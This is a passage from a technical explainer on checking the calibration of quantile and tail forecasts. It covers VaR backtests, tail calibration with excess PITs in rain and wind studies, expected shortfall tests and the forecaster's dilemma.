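The dynamic quantile test isn't always the strictest of the three, though. GARCH-t passed it on 10 series but passed Kupiec's test on only 8. The version used here has six coefficients and a critical value of 12.6, so a moderate error in the average rate may not cause a failure. RiskMetrics, a simple volatility model that assumes normal returns, passed the joint test on three more series than it passed Kupiec's. A coverage ratio of 5 fails Kupiec's test, which has a critical value of 3.84, but passes the joint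 test if the independence ratio is near zero. Reporting only the joint result can therefore hide a failure in one of its parts.

Alswaidan, Jin and Varner (2026), in *Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns*, found a similar split at the 1% level for an S&P 500 fund. They tested VaR forecasts on 572 days that they hadn't used for fitting, so a correct model would average 5.7 exceedances. Their own models assume that the market switches between hidden regimes. In Engle and Manganelli's CAViaR model, each day's quantile depends on the previous day's quantile and return.

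| Model | Exceedances | Independence ratio | p-value, joint test | p-value, dynamic quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov, 3 regimes | 9 | 2.36 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Hidden Markov, 18 regimes | 9 | 2.36 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Filtered bootstrap | 8 | 2.81 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| CAViaR | 6 | 3.97 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

All four models passed the joint test, but three failed the dynamic quantile test. CAViaR also failed the separate independence test, but it passed the joint test because its number of exceedances was almost perfect.

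This evidence is weaker than it looks, because each independence ratio in the table is exactly what a single pair of consecutive exceedances would produce. Even if exceedances were independent, a model with 6 in 572 days would have at least one such pair about 5% of the time, and a model with 9 would have one about 12% of the time. A single pair can also have too much effect on the dynamic quantile test. With 10 exceedances in 1,000 days and only a constant and yesterday's exceedance in the regression, one consecutive pair raises the statistic to 8.3, well above the 5% critical value of 5.99. The difference between p-values of 0.06 and 0.04 is therefore a poor reason to prefer the model with 3 regimes. The gold results are better evidence that the tests really differ, because they rest on more than 40 exceedances per model and much smaller p-values.

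Tests can also seem to disagree about clustering because the dynamic quantile test detects a wrong average rate of exceedances as well as wrong timing. *Modeling and Forecasting Tail Risk Spillovers* (Lacava, 2026) tested 5% VaR from a volatility model on 11 large American stocks. The exceedances showed no significant clustering for 8 of the stocks, yet the dynamic quantile test rejected the model for 8 of them at the 5% level. Seven of those 8 had also failed Kupiec's test. For Merck, for example, only 3.7% of returns fell below the forecast 5% quantile. These failures therefore don't show that the timing was wrong. Checking the individual coefficients, or at least a separate coverage test, helps in interpreting a rejection.

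### What banks' own records show

Most studies of VaR use invented portfolios, because banks rarely release their daily results. For a 2002 study, however, Jeremy Berkowitz and James O'Brien obtained the VaR forecasts of six large American banks. According to Christoffersen and Pelletier, the banks had fewer exceedances than expected, but the exceedances were large and appeared to cluster, both in time and across banks.

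A bank is more likely to fail if its large losses come in quick succession, and the financial system is in more danger if several banks have large losses at once. These banks would have seemed cautious to a supervisor who only counted exceedances, but being cautious on average does little to prevent losses from clustering in either way.

Berkowitz and colleagues later obtained at least two years of daily profits and losses, along with the 99% VaR, from each of four trading businesses within one large international bank. The profits and losses of all four had periods of high volatility, at different times. The VaR didn't always track this volatility. In one business it drifted away from the profits and losses for long periods, and in another it seemed to jump between levels without a corresponding change in the profits and losses.

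The bank used historical simulation, which applies past market movements to the positions it holds today. Berkowitz and colleagues point out that this can make VaR jump for no apparent reason. If a trader buys a large amount of an asset that was recently volatile, VaR rises at once, even though the business has had no unusual losses. That rise may be sensible. The method's slow reaction to a crisis is more worrying. Historical simulation was still the industry standard for one-day VaR at the time, and Christoffersen and Pelletier say that many practitioners saw its lack of a model as a great benefit.

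### Regressing outcomes on the forecast

Tests based on exceedances ignore how far each outcome was from the forecast. Dimitriadis and Puke instead used quantile regression to regress the outcomes themselves on the forecast and checked whether the fitted line was the diagonal. In *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality*, Fosten, Gutknecht and Pohle (2024) do this for several quantile levels and forecast horizons together.

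The test checks for autocalibration, which means that a forecast is the correct quantile given only the forecast itself. This is weaker than full optimality, which requires the forecast to be correct given everything the forecaster knew. The constant forecast of 3.32 is autocalibrated because it contains no information about which days are turbulent. Fosten and colleagues offer an extended test to detect this fault, which adds other known variables to the regression. If a forecast passes the basic test but fails the extended one, the added variables contain information that the forecaster should have used.

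They applied the basic test to VaR for the S&P 500 from a standard GARCH model, at the 1%, 2.5% and 5% levels and for horizons of 1 to 10 trading days. Multi-day forecasts overlap, so one crash can cause several exceedances in a row even if every forecast was correct. They therefore computed critical values by resampling blocks of consecutive days. The test rejected autocalibration, and the errors were larger at longer horizons and more extreme levels.

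The forecasts tended to understate risk in calm periods and overstate it in stressful ones, the reverse of what happens with a constant forecast. Suppose, for example, that the fitted line is −0.8 + 0.8 × forecast, with returns in percent. On a calm day with a forecast of −2, the line gives −2.4, so the risk is greater than forecast. On a stressful day with a forecast of −8, it gives −7.2, so the risk is smaller than forecast. The forecasts vary too much. An evaluator who assumed that VaR models always fail in a crisis could have missed this.

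The same approach can show which variables are hard to forecast. Fosten and colleagues applied it to simple quantile regressions that predict American economic data from financial conditions. The joint test across four series rejected autocalibration, but they found miscalibration only in the inflation series, not in industrial production or employment growth. Calibration was again worse at the most extreme level they tested.

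### Comparing models by their conditional coverage

A forecaster choosing between imperfect models needs to know which has the smaller coverage errors. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2023), in *Out-of-sample tests for conditional quantile coverage an application to Growth-at-Risk*, measure these errors. For each forecast, they estimate the actual chance that the outcome is at or below the forecast, given the variables that any of the competing models used. They then subtract the intended level, apply a loss such as the square to the difference, and judge the model with the lower average loss to be better.

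For the constant forecast of 3.32, the chance of an exceedance is 0.96 percentage points too low on calm days and 3.8 points too high on turbulent ones. The average squared error is

0.8 × 0.96² + 0.2 × 3.8² = 3.6,

which corresponds to a typical error of about 1.9 percentage points. A forecaster who issued 2.33 on calm days and 4.65 on turbulent ones would have no error at all. Both have exactly 99% coverage on average, so a plain coverage test couldn't separate them.

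Both models should be judged on the same set of variables. If each were judged only on its own variables, the one that ignored volatility would look perfect. In real data, though, the evaluator has to estimate the chance of an exceedance in each circumstance, which is difficult when exceedances are rare.

Corradi and colleagues applied their method to Growth-at-Risk, a low quantile of future economic growth that institutions such as the International Monetary Fund use to monitor recession risk. The benchmark model predicted growth from an index of American financial conditions. No competitor beat it on quarterly GDP, but some models with other predictors did better one quarter ahead on monthly industrial production. Corradi and colleagues think the difference is probably due to the larger sample that monthly data provide, so the failure to beat the benchmark on GDP is weak evidence that it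 is the best model.

Corradi and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison still averages over circumstances and gives less weight to rare, extreme events. A model can therefore rank higher because it is slightly better on ordinary days, even if it is worse in a crisis. Anyone mainly concerned with crises should also look at the estimated errors in those conditions.

### Betting against the forecaster

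All these tests assume that the evaluator fixes the sample size in advance. In practice, people check forecasts as results come in and stop when something looks wrong. If they run an ordinary 5% test every week, the chance that a correct forecast fails at least once is far higher than 5%.

Antonov, Pibernik and colleagues (2026), in *Bet on Features*, designed an audit that remains valid however often people look at it. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on exceedances. Before each outcome, the auditor chooses a stake a. With I equal to 1 for an exceedance and 0 otherwise, the outcome multiplies the money by

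1 + a × (I − (1 − τ)).

For a 99% forecast and a stake of 4, an exceedance multiplies the money by 4.96, while a day without one multiplies it by 0.96. If the true chance of an exceedance is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 4.96 + 0.99 × 0.96 = 1, so the bet is fair. A negative stake is a bet that exceedances are rarer than forecast.

An auditor is unlikely to get rich from fair bets, and a theorem called Ville's inequality bounds the chance. If the forecasts are calibrated given what the auditor knows, the probability that the auditor's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore reject the forecasts as soon as the money reaches that level, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm over the whole audit. This holds even if the outcomes depend on each other or their distribution changes over time.

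Suppose an auditor can recognise turbulent days and bets 4 against the constant forecast only on those days. Exceedances occur on 4.8% of turbulent days instead of 1%, so the auditor's money typically reaches 20 units after about 80 of them. An auditor who can't recognise turbulent days and places the same bet every day will lose nearly all the money in the long run, because exceedances occur on no more than 1% of days overall. Both audits are valid, but only the first reliably exposes the fault.

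Antonov and colleagues make this dependence on the auditor's knowledge explicit. For example, a wholesaler checking a shop's demand forecasts may know total sales but not when the shop runs promotions. Forecasts that are wrong only during promotions could look calibrated to the wholesaler forever. In their method, the auditor lists features such as promotions or days of the week, and an algorithm learns from past results how much to bet on each. The learned weights indicate where the forecasts go wrong.

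They tried this on sales forecasts from Chronos-2, which had the best-calibrated 99% quantiles of the models compared earlier. At middle quantile levels, audits that ignored features such as promotions and Saturdays rarely rejected its forecasts, but audits that included them found clear miscalibration. We can't infer from these results how Chronos-2 does in the tail, where an auditor would have to wait much longer for exceedances.

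### No sample covers every circumstance

Conditional coverage must hold in every circumstance that someone could have recognised in advance, and no finite record can check them all. Five yes-or-no conditions, such as whether volatility is high or whether it is Monday, divide the data into 32 groups. Over 1,000 days, a correct 99% forecast would average only 0.3 exceedances per group. A regression avoids this split by assuming that the effects of the conditions add up, but it can then miss a danger that appears only when two of them coincide.

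The evaluator therefore has to choose which variables to include, and the test may miss a fault that depends on something else. Adding variables can catch more kinds of fault, but each extra coefficient raises the critical value and makes faults harder to detect. Testing many variables one at a time is worse, because a correct forecast tested against 20 unrelated variables has a 64% chance of failing at least one test at the 5% level. A rejection is much more convincing if the evaluator named the variable before seeing the results.

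In finance, recent volatility and the forecast itself are sensible variables to test first, because they are always available and the most common faults depend on them. Other fields need other variables, such as promotions for a shop's sales or the season for a river's level. No test on past data can rule out that a forecast will fail in conditions that have never occurred before.

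## Is the forecast right above a high threshold?

An exceedance count records only whether a river passed its forecast quantile, so passing it by a centimetre counts the same as passing it by ten metres. Anyone building a flood wall or setting aside capital against losses needs to know how far outcomes exceed a high threshold as well as how often. Allen and colleagues propose checking whether a forecast gets both right, and call a forecast that does tail calibrated.

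### How the check works

The evaluator first fixes a threshold t in the units of the outcome, such as 10 millimetres of rain. The forecast probability of exceeding t then changes from day to day, whereas in the coverage tests the probability level is fixed and the forecast value changes.

The occurrence ratio shows whether outcomes pass the threshold as often as forecast:

occurrence ratio = (number of outcomes above t) / (sum over all cases of the forecast probabilities of an outcome above t).

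If a forecaster's daily probabilities of more than 10 mm of rain add up to 8 over a year, but 12 days are that wet, the ratio of observed to expected wet days is 1.5. A ratio above 1 means that the forecaster gave too low a probability of exceeding the threshold.

For severity, the evaluator takes only the cases that passed the threshold and computes an excess PIT for each. With F(z) as the forecast probability of an outcome at or below z, and y as the outcome, this is

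excess PIT = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)).

Suppose the forecast gave a 4% chance of more than 10 mm of rain and a 1% chance of more than 20 mm, and exactly 20 mm fell. The excess PIT is (0.99 − 0.96)/0.04 = 0.75, which is the forecast probability of at most 20 mm given that more than 10 mm falls. If the forecast tail is calibrated, excess PIT values are uniform between 0 and 1. Too many values near 1 mean that the tail is too light.

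Using the PIT scale is less simple than comparing the sizes of the excesses directly, but it avoids a problem that direct comparison has at very high thresholds. If the true and forecast tails are both heavy, the chance of an excess smaller than one millimetre shrinks towards zero in both as the threshold rises. The two probabilities therefore become almost equal, however different the tails are.

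The last step combines the two halves. For each u between 0 and 1, the combined ratio is

R(u) = (number of outcomes above t with an excess PIT at or below u) / (sum of the forecast probabilities of an outcome above t),

and for a calibrated tail it equals u. At u = 1 it is simply the occurrence ratio. Allen and colleagues define tail calibration by what happens as t rises towards the largest possible outcome, but with real data an evaluator can only try a few finite thresholds.

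Here are both halves for the worked example, at the point where its error begins and at its forecast 99% quantile:

| | Threshold 1.645 | Threshold 3.25 | Calibrated tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence ratio | 1.00 | 1.29 | 1 |
| Share of excess PITs above 0.5 | 53% | 63% | 50% |
| Share of excess PITs above 0.9 | 16% | 25% | 10% |

At a threshold of 1.645 the occurrence ratio is perfect, but the excess PITs show that the tail is too light, and they need far fewer cases to do so than the ordinary PIT. The largest gap between their distribution and a uniform one is 0.062, which equals the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test's critical distance at about 470 exceedances, or 9,500 cases. The same test on the ordinary PIT needs 190,000 cases, because including the 95% of outcomes below the threshold shrinks the gap by a factor of 20.

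However, errors can cancel out in the combined ratio. At the threshold of 3.25, only 54% of excess PITs are at or below 0.7, but multiplying this by the occurrence ratio of 1.29 gives 0.70, the same as for a calibrated tail. The curve stays close to the diagonal up to that point and clearly leaves it only near the right-hand end. To prevent this, Wessel and colleagues suggest multiplying the occurrence ratio by the quantiles of the excess PITs instead. When a tail is too light, both factors are too large, so the errors reinforce each other. In the worked example, the median excess PIT is 0.65, and multiplying by 1.29 gives 0.85, well above the 0.5 expected of a calibrated tail.

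### Why neither half is enough

If a forecaster gives every large outcome twice its true probability, the excess PITs are still uniform, because the doubling affects the numerator and denominator of the excess PIT equally and cancels out. Only the occurrence ratio, which is 0.5, shows the exaggeration.

Allen and colleagues illustrate the opposite failure with a "misinformed" forecaster. Each outcome follows an exponential distribution whose scale varies from case to case. The forecaster issues exponential distributions with scales drawn from the same distribution as the true scales, but independently of them. The forecast probability of exceeding any threshold is therefore right on average, and the occurrence ratio is 1 at every threshold.

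But large outcomes occur mostly when the true scale is large, and the forecaster's scale is no larger than usual then. If the long-run distribution has a shape of 0.25, as in the worked example, 77% of the outcomes above its 99th percentile exceed that threshold by more than the forecaster's median excess. At the 99.99th percentile the share is 91%, and it approaches 100% as the threshold rises.

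This failure can happen only when the forecast varies from one occasion to the next. If a forecaster issues the same distribution every time, the occurrence ratios at all higher thresholds also determine the severity, because an outcome far above one threshold exceeds higher ones too. A single occurrence ratio is still not enough to determine the severity, as the perfect ratio at 1.645 shows.

### A calibrated forecast can have a bad tail, and the reverse

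In one example from Allen and colleagues, outcomes follow a generalized Pareto distribution with scale 1 and shape 0.25. The forecast is exactly right above 5, where 4% of outcomes lie, so its tail is perfectly calibrated. But it assigns zero probability to values below 1, where 59% of outcomes fall. Someone who cares only about values above 5 could use this forecast safely, even though it would fail any check of overall calibration.

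The reverse example is a variant of the unfocused forecaster. The outcome y is uniform between 0 and 1, and the forecaster issues either a uniform distribution from −1 to 1 or one from 0 to 2, chosen at random with equal probability. The PIT is (y + 1)/2 for the first forecast and y/2 for the second. The two forecasts' opposite errors cancel, so the overall PIT distribution is uniform.

At a threshold of 0.9, the two forecasts give a 5% and a 55% chance of exceeding it, or 30% on average, but only 10% of outcomes do. The occurrence ratio is therefore 0.33, and it falls to 0.04 at a threshold of 0.99. The errors no longer cancel because the forecast that is too high contributes nearly all of the predicted exceedances.

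### Why selecting cases by their outcome is fair here

The excess PIT uses only cases that turned out large, and picking cases by their outcome usually biases an evaluation. Suppose a forecaster correctly issues a standard normal distribution every time, and an evaluator computes ordinary PITs for outcomes above 1.645. All of these PITs exceed 0.95, so the forecaster appears to have badly underestimated every outcome.

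The excess PIT avoids this by comparing each outcome above t with what the forecast implies for outcomes above t. It is the ordinary PIT under the part of the forecast distribution F above t, rescaled so that its total probability is 1. If outcomes follow F, those above t follow this rescaled distribution, so their excess PITs are uniform. A perfect forecaster therefore passes at every threshold, on average, and gains nothing by exaggerating.

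This protects honest forecasters but doesn't catch all dishonest ones, because the excess PITs ignore cases where the forecaster predicted an extreme that didn't occur. When Wessel and colleagues trained models with a penalty on non-uniform excess PITs alone, the models made those values more uniform by moving large amounts of probability beyond the threshold, and they strongly over-predicted how often outcomes would pass it. The occurrence ratio has to accompany the excess PITs because the ratio's denominator includes every case.

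### Why the long-run distribution passes

A forecaster who always issues the long-run distribution of outcomes is tail calibrated. Allen and colleagues showed this with a version of the simulation by Taillardat and colleagues described earlier, in which outcomes are exponential with varying scales. The long-run forecast has the wrong type of tail in every case, but it passes at every threshold because the check pools all cases. A forecaster who knows each case's scale but multiplies it by 1.4 fails, even though their forecasts have the right type of tail.

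The remedy is to sort the cases into groups by something known in advance (stratify them) and repeat the check in each group. When Allen and colleagues sorted their cases into three groups by scale, the long-run forecast failed, while a forecast that used the true scale passed in all three.

In the earlier example of calm and turbulent days, the constant forecast's occurrence ratio at the threshold of 3.32 is 1 over all days, but 0.04 on calm days and 4.8 on turbulent ones.

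The forecast itself is a useful variable to sort by. Suppose a forecaster multiplies the true probability of every large outcome by 1.5 or 0.5, at random. The forecaster passes the pooled check because the average forecast probability is right and the excess PITs are uniform. Sorting the cases by forecast probability separates the overestimates from the underestimates and gives occurrence ratios of 0.67 and 2, respectively.

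Allen and colleagues suggest that stratifying could also help to rank forecasters, because a forecaster whose tail forecasts stay calibrated given more information is better informed about extremes. But this doesn't rank two forecasters who both fail, or who pass for non-overlapping kinds of information. Stratifying also divides an already small number of exceedances among the groups.

### Rain in central Europe

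Allen and colleagues applied the check to one-day-ahead rain forecasts for 112 weather stations in 2017 and 2018, which gave 81,548 pairs of forecast and observation. Each forecast started as an ensemble of 51 simulations of the same day from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The raw ensemble gives zero probability to any amount of rain above its wettest simulation, so they also tested three ways of turning it into a smooth distribution.

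The simplest of the three methods fits a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with exponential tails, to the ensemble's mean and standard deviation. The other two use 20 years of past forecasts to correct the mean and spread, with parameters chosen to minimise the CRPS. One of these uses a logistic distribution, and the other uses a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution, a family that can have heavier tails.

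By the usual measures, the two corrected models are about equally good. Both are much better calibrated overall than the raw ensemble, and the logistic model's CRPS is roughly 1% better than the GEV model's. An evaluator who used only these measures would choose the logistic model.

Allen and colleagues then checked the forecasts above thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 mm, roughly the 97th, 99th and 99.5th percentiles of observed rain. The logistic model's tail was far too light, while the GEV model's curves lay close to the diagonal. The raw ensemble also did badly, and its errors grew with the threshold. Smoothing the ensemble without correcting it improved its tail but worsened its overall calibration.

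They also tested the two halves separately, using a binomial test for occurrence and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for the excess PITs. At 10 and 15 mm, the p-values of the logistic model, the raw ensemble and the smoothed ensemble were all zero to numerical precision on both tests. The GEV model's were:

| Threshold | Approximate number of cases above it | p-value, severity | p-value, occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
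| 5 mm | 2,400 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| 10 mm | 800 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| 15 mm | 400 | 0.83 | 0.04 |

So the better model fails one of the two tests at every threshold, though it is still better than the logistic model. With 2,400 exceedances, the severity test rejects a model if the gap is larger than about 0.03, and many users could accept a gap of that size. At 15 mm the gap must exceed about 0.07 for the test to reject, so the p-value of 0.83 partly reflects the smaller sample.

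The tests assume independent cases, but one band of rain can reach dozens of stations on the same day. The evidence against the models is therefore weaker than it appears from the p-values. This dependence could explain the GEV model's p-value of 0.04, but it is unlikely to explain p-values of zero.

The results in the study's supplement are a more serious reason for doubt. There, each station has its own threshold, a high quantile of the local rainfall. Occurrence forecasts were more reliable with these thresholds, but the excess PITs were not uniform for any method, and the corrected forecasts had tails that were too light. The supplement mentions three methods and the main study has four, so it isn't clear whether these results include the GEV model. The logistic model's failure is well established, but the GEV model's success may depend on using the same threshold at every station.

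The CRPS could not have revealed the fault in the logistic model's tail, for the reasons given earlier. The fault was not caused by a lack of information about the weather, since a forecaster who ignored the ensemble and issued the long-run distribution of rain would have had a calibrated tail.

### Wind in the United Kingdom

A forecaster whose model predicts extreme values poorly can try training it differently. Wessel and colleagues tried this with 72-hour forecasts of wind speed at 124 British weather stations. They trained on data from April 2019 to December 2020 and tested on the following 15 months. Their threshold was 12.5 metres per second, roughly the 97.5th percentile.

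They compared three classes of model. The first, a linear model, assumes a normal distribution cut off at zero and uses simple formulas to calculate its centre and spread from the weather ensemble. The second keeps that distribution but uses a neural network to set its centre and spread. The third, a generative network, assumes no particular distribution and produces 250 possible wind speeds for each case.

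All three classes had trouble in the tail when trained to minimise the CRPS. The linear model looked calibrated overall, but its tail was too light. Wessel and colleagues trained each type of network 100 times with different random starting values. The 100 neural networks of the second class had almost the same CRPS and overall calibration, but some had reasonable tails and others had severely wrong ones. Someone who trained one network and checked only its CRPS would have got a good or a bad tail by luck. All 100 generative networks were miscalibrated in the tail, so a more flexible model didn't solve the problem.

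Wessel and colleagues then added a second term to the training loss:

loss = CRPS + γ × tail miscalibration,

where tail miscalibration is the average distance from the diagonal in their version of the combined plot, and γ sets how much it counts. As an alternative, they added a threshold-weighted CRPS, which scores only the part of the forecast above 12.5 metres per second. The table gives the published results for γ = 5, relative to training on the CRPS alone.

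| Model | Added term | Tail miscalibration | Overall miscalibration | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Tail penalty | 65% lower | 187% higher | 4.77% worse |
| Linear | Weighted CRPS | 45% lower | 14% higher | 0.09% worse |
| Neural network | Tail penalty | 2% lower | 16% higher | 0.12% worse |
| Neural network | Weighted CRPS | 49% lower | 10% lower | 0.11% worse |
| Generative network | Tail penalty | 57% lower | 42% higher | 0.98% worse |
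| Generative network | Weighted CRPS | 49% lower | 1% lower | 0.15% worse |

The linear model's overall calibration error was initially so small that the 187% increase is smaller, in absolute terms, than the 65% improvement in the tail. The two added terms are on different scales, so the same γ doesn't make them equally strong. Even so, the weighted CRPS cut tail miscalibration by almost half in every class while raising CRPS by at most 0.15%, which is a reasonable tradeoff.

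The 2% for the neural networks is an average over 100 very different cases. Networks with bad tails improved a lot. Some that already had good tails got slightly worse, because the penalty depends on few exceedances and adds noise to training. The penalty also made the 100 networks' tails much more alike, which is useful to someone who can train only one.

CRPS training doesn't always produce a bad tail. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) report that an AI model trained on the CRPS had an occurrence ratio of about 0.97 for record-breaking heat, compared with 1.48 for a physics-based ensemble.

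### When is the trade worth making?

Fitting the tail conflicts with fitting the rest of the distribution only when the model can't match the true distribution. If some setting of the model does match it, that setting has the best expected CRPS and no miscalibration anywhere, so adding a penalty for miscalibration doesn't change the best solution. But a normal distribution, for example, has only a centre and a spread, so making it wide enough for storms also makes it too wide for ordinary days.

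Wessel and colleagues show this with two invented forecasts. The first is calibrated overall but wrong in the tail. The second is exactly right above the centre of the distribution but twice as wide as it should be below it. They looked for the mixture of the two with the best logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the forecast density at the outcome, so lower is better. That mixture gave the first forecast a weight of 72% and scored 1.52, compared with 1.53 for the first alone and 1.58 for the second. It was calibrated neither overall nor in the tail. As they increased the tail penalty, the mixture moved towards the second forecast, which corrected the tail but worsened the score by 0.06.

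A sensible first step is therefore to try a distribution with a more suitable tail. In the rainfall study, switching from a logistic to a GEV distribution made the CRPS about 1% worse but removed most of the tail error without any penalty term.

If that isn't possible, the choice depends on what people use the forecast for. The linear wind model's average CRPS was 1.01 metres per second, so making it 4.77% worse adds about 0.05. A port that stops its cranes in high winds should accept that increase in return for storm probabilities it can trust, but an electricity trader who sells a wind farm's ordinary output has little reason to. Neither gains anything from a penalty if the tail forecasts were already good.

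Correcting the forecast after training can avoid part of the trade-off. Shahroudi and Kull (2026), in *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold*, use held-out data to learn two corrections, one for the probability of passing the threshold and one for the distribution of the excess PITs. The corrections don't change the relative probabilities of outcomes below the threshold. The method also works on a model that the user can't retrain.

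They tested the method on eight standard datasets, with the threshold at the 90th percentile. Repairing a network trained on the CRPS reduced its average tail miscalibration from 17.4 to 13.6 percentage points and improved the CRPS by 0.8%. Training with a tail penalty instead gave an average miscalibration of 15.0 points and made the CRPS 5.6% worse. But the repaired network had lower tail miscalibration in only 23 of 40 paired comparisons, so this is weak evidence that repair beats retraining.

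The remaining 13.6 points may be mostly chance in the smaller datasets. With five exceedances in the test data, even a perfect forecast's excess PITs would deviate from uniformity by about 14 points on average. Having few exceedances also makes the corrections unreliable, and Shahroudi and Kull found in simulations that the corrections could then make forecasts worse. The method reduces this risk by applying only part of the severity correction.

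Recalibrating the whole distribution does not reliably correct the tail. Shahroudi and Kull simulated two groups of cases with opposite errors that cancelled in the overall PIT. Because the overall PIT showed no error to correct, ordinary recalibration left a tail error of 6.5 points, while their method reduced it to 3.6.

### Expected shortfall

In finance, the usual measure of severity is expected shortfall, the average loss beyond the VaR. Because it is a single amount of money, it is easier to build into a capital rule than a distribution of excess PITs. It is now central to market risk regulation.

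If the outcomes in the worked example are losses, the true 99% quantile is 3.63 and losses beyond it exceed it by 1.99 on average, so the true expected shortfall is 5.62. The forecast quantile is 3.25 and the forecast average excess is 1, which gives an expected shortfall of 4.25. The forecast is 10% too low for the quantile but 24% too low for the expected shortfall, because the expected shortfall includes the part of the tail where the forecast is worst.

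To test a forecast of expected shortfall, take a level τ and a quantile q, and replace each loss y by

y* = q + max(y − q, 0) / (1 − τ).

If q is the true quantile, the average of y* is the expected shortfall. A small error in q barely changes this average, because raising q lowers the second term by almost the same amount. In the worked example, using the wrong quantile, 3.25, gives an average y* of 5.67, which is close to the true expected shortfall of 5.62 and far from the forecast of 4.25.

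But y* is very noisy. At level 0.99, a loss one unit beyond the quantile adds 100 to y*, and on 99% of days the loss adds nothing. In the worked example, the average over 1,000 days has a standard error of about 1.2, so an evaluator could easily miss a gap of 1.4.

*Backtesting High-Dimensional Expected Shortfall* (Du, Escanciano and Pei, 2026) reviews the main kinds of test. In 2014, Carlo Acerbi and Balázs Szekely compared actual losses beyond the VaR with the forecast shortfall. In 2017, Du and Escanciano used "cumulative violations", which record how far into the forecast tail each loss falls, much as an excess PIT does. In 2022, Sebastian Bayer and Timo Dimitriadis built a test on the scores that suit VaR and expected shortfall jointly. The newest tests, from 2026, let a supervisor check forecasts continuously and stop at any time, like the betting audits described earlier. However,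 they test only for underestimated risk.

Du and colleagues address a fault in the tests. Forecasters increasingly use dozens of predictors and methods that shrink the less useful coefficients towards zero. This shrinkage leaves small systematic errors, which can lead a conventional test to reject a correctly specified model. In their simulations, conventional tests at the 5% level rejected such models in 11.5% to 39.5% of samples, and more data didn't help. Their correction takes the variable that the evaluator tests against and removes the part that the model's own predictors can explain. The corrected test rejected correctly specified models in 3.0% to 8.5% of samples.

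They then forecast the expected shortfall of economic growth in the G7 countries, which is average growth in the worst 10% of cases. For the United States, the corrected test rejected a model based only on past growth, with a p-value of 0.012 after adjusting for 14 tests. Financial conditions, investment growth and interest rates contained information that the model missed, even though an automatic selection method had added no financial predictors to it. For one Canadian model, the correction raised the p-value from 0.0002 to 0.81 on one set of variables and lowered it from 0.78 to 0.006 on another.

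These results are based on about 70 quarters per country, so only about seven should fall in the worst 10%. An average over so few cases also can't distinguish many moderate shortfalls from one extreme shortfall. Plotting the excess PITs alongside the test would at least show which of the two produced the result.

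## Why not judge forecasts only on the cases that turned out extreme?

Judging forecasts only on the days when a flood or crash happened makes even perfect forecasts look bad and rewards forecasters who exaggerate the risk. The method might still appeal to someone worried about such events, because leaving out the quiet days seems to avoid the dilution that makes average scores so insensitive to the tail.

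Suppose an evaluator keeps only the outcomes in the worked example that are above the true 95th percentile, 1.645. A perfect 95% quantile forecast equals 1.645, so all of these outcomes exceed it and its coverage on them is 0%.

To reach 95% coverage on these cases, the forecaster would have to forecast 6.10, which also minimizes the average pinball loss at level 0.95 over the same cases. But only 0.25% of all outcomes exceed 6.10, so the forecaster would be reporting the 99.75% quantile as the 95% quantile.

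Squared error has the same problem. For any fixed forecast x, the average squared error on the selected cases is

(variance of the selected outcomes) + (x − mean of the selected outcomes)²,

which is lowest when x is the mean of the extremes. In the worked example that mean is 2.98, while the mean of all outcomes is 0.05. The winning forecaster would predict 2.98 every day, a value that fewer than 2% of outcomes reach.

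### The forecaster's dilemma

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gave this problem its name. If the public judges forecasters only after a catastrophe, forecasters can look good by always predicting one, and an honest forecaster has to choose between being accurate and appearing so.

A simulation of 10,000 outcomes illustrates this. Each outcome is normal with variance 2/3 around a mean that itself varies with variance 1/3, so the outcomes overall are standard normal. The perfect forecaster knows the mean in each case. The long-run forecaster always issues the standard normal distribution. The extremist knows the mean but adds 2.5 to it.

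| Forecaster | Squared error, all cases | Squared error, outcomes above 1.64 | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, outcomes above 1.64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Long-run | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster over all cases but the best on the largest 5% of outcomes. These outcomes average about 2.06, partly because the mean was high and partly because of luck, which nobody could have forecast. On these cases the perfect forecasts average 0.69, which is 1.37 too low, and the extremist's average 3.19, which is 1.13 too high.

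The effect is stronger when outcomes are harder to predict. If the known mean explained nearly all the variation, luck would matter little, and the extremist would score worse even on the selected cases.

Using a proper score on full distributions doesn't help if the evaluator then discards the ordinary cases. Lerch and colleagues explain that forecasters then get the best expected score by taking the true distribution, cutting off everything below the threshold, and scaling up the rest to a total probability of 1. That means forecasting every day that an extreme is certain.

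People do judge forecasters only on extreme cases. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the press celebrated economists who had predicted it. After the L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people in 2009, an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison over the lack of a warning. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes a more everyday case in which a shop sells out of strawberries by midday and the manager asks whether the forecast was any good. If the manager asks only on such days, even a calibrated demand forecast will seem too low.

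### Which cases can an evaluator leave out?

Evaluators can avoid this problem and still focus on the tail by scoring only tail quantile levels, as long as they score every case. With the pinball loss at level 0.99, for example, quiet days still count against a forecaster whose 99% quantile was needlessly high.

Selecting cases by something known before the outcome is also sound. An evaluator might keep only winter days, or only days when the forecast itself was high. The true distribution given that information is still the best possible forecast in every remaining case, so this selection doesn't penalize an honest forecaster. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, outcomes that follow perfect forecasts above 2 equal those forecasts on average. Outcomes that follow the extremist's forecasts above 2 are on average 2.5 lower than forecast, which reveals the exaggeration.

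If the evaluator keeps only the cases in which a forecaster predicted an extreme, the extremes that the forecaster missed are left out. The evaluator also can't test a forecaster who never predicts an extreme. Comparing two forecasters requires the same cases for both, which usually means keeping only those in which both predicted an extreme.

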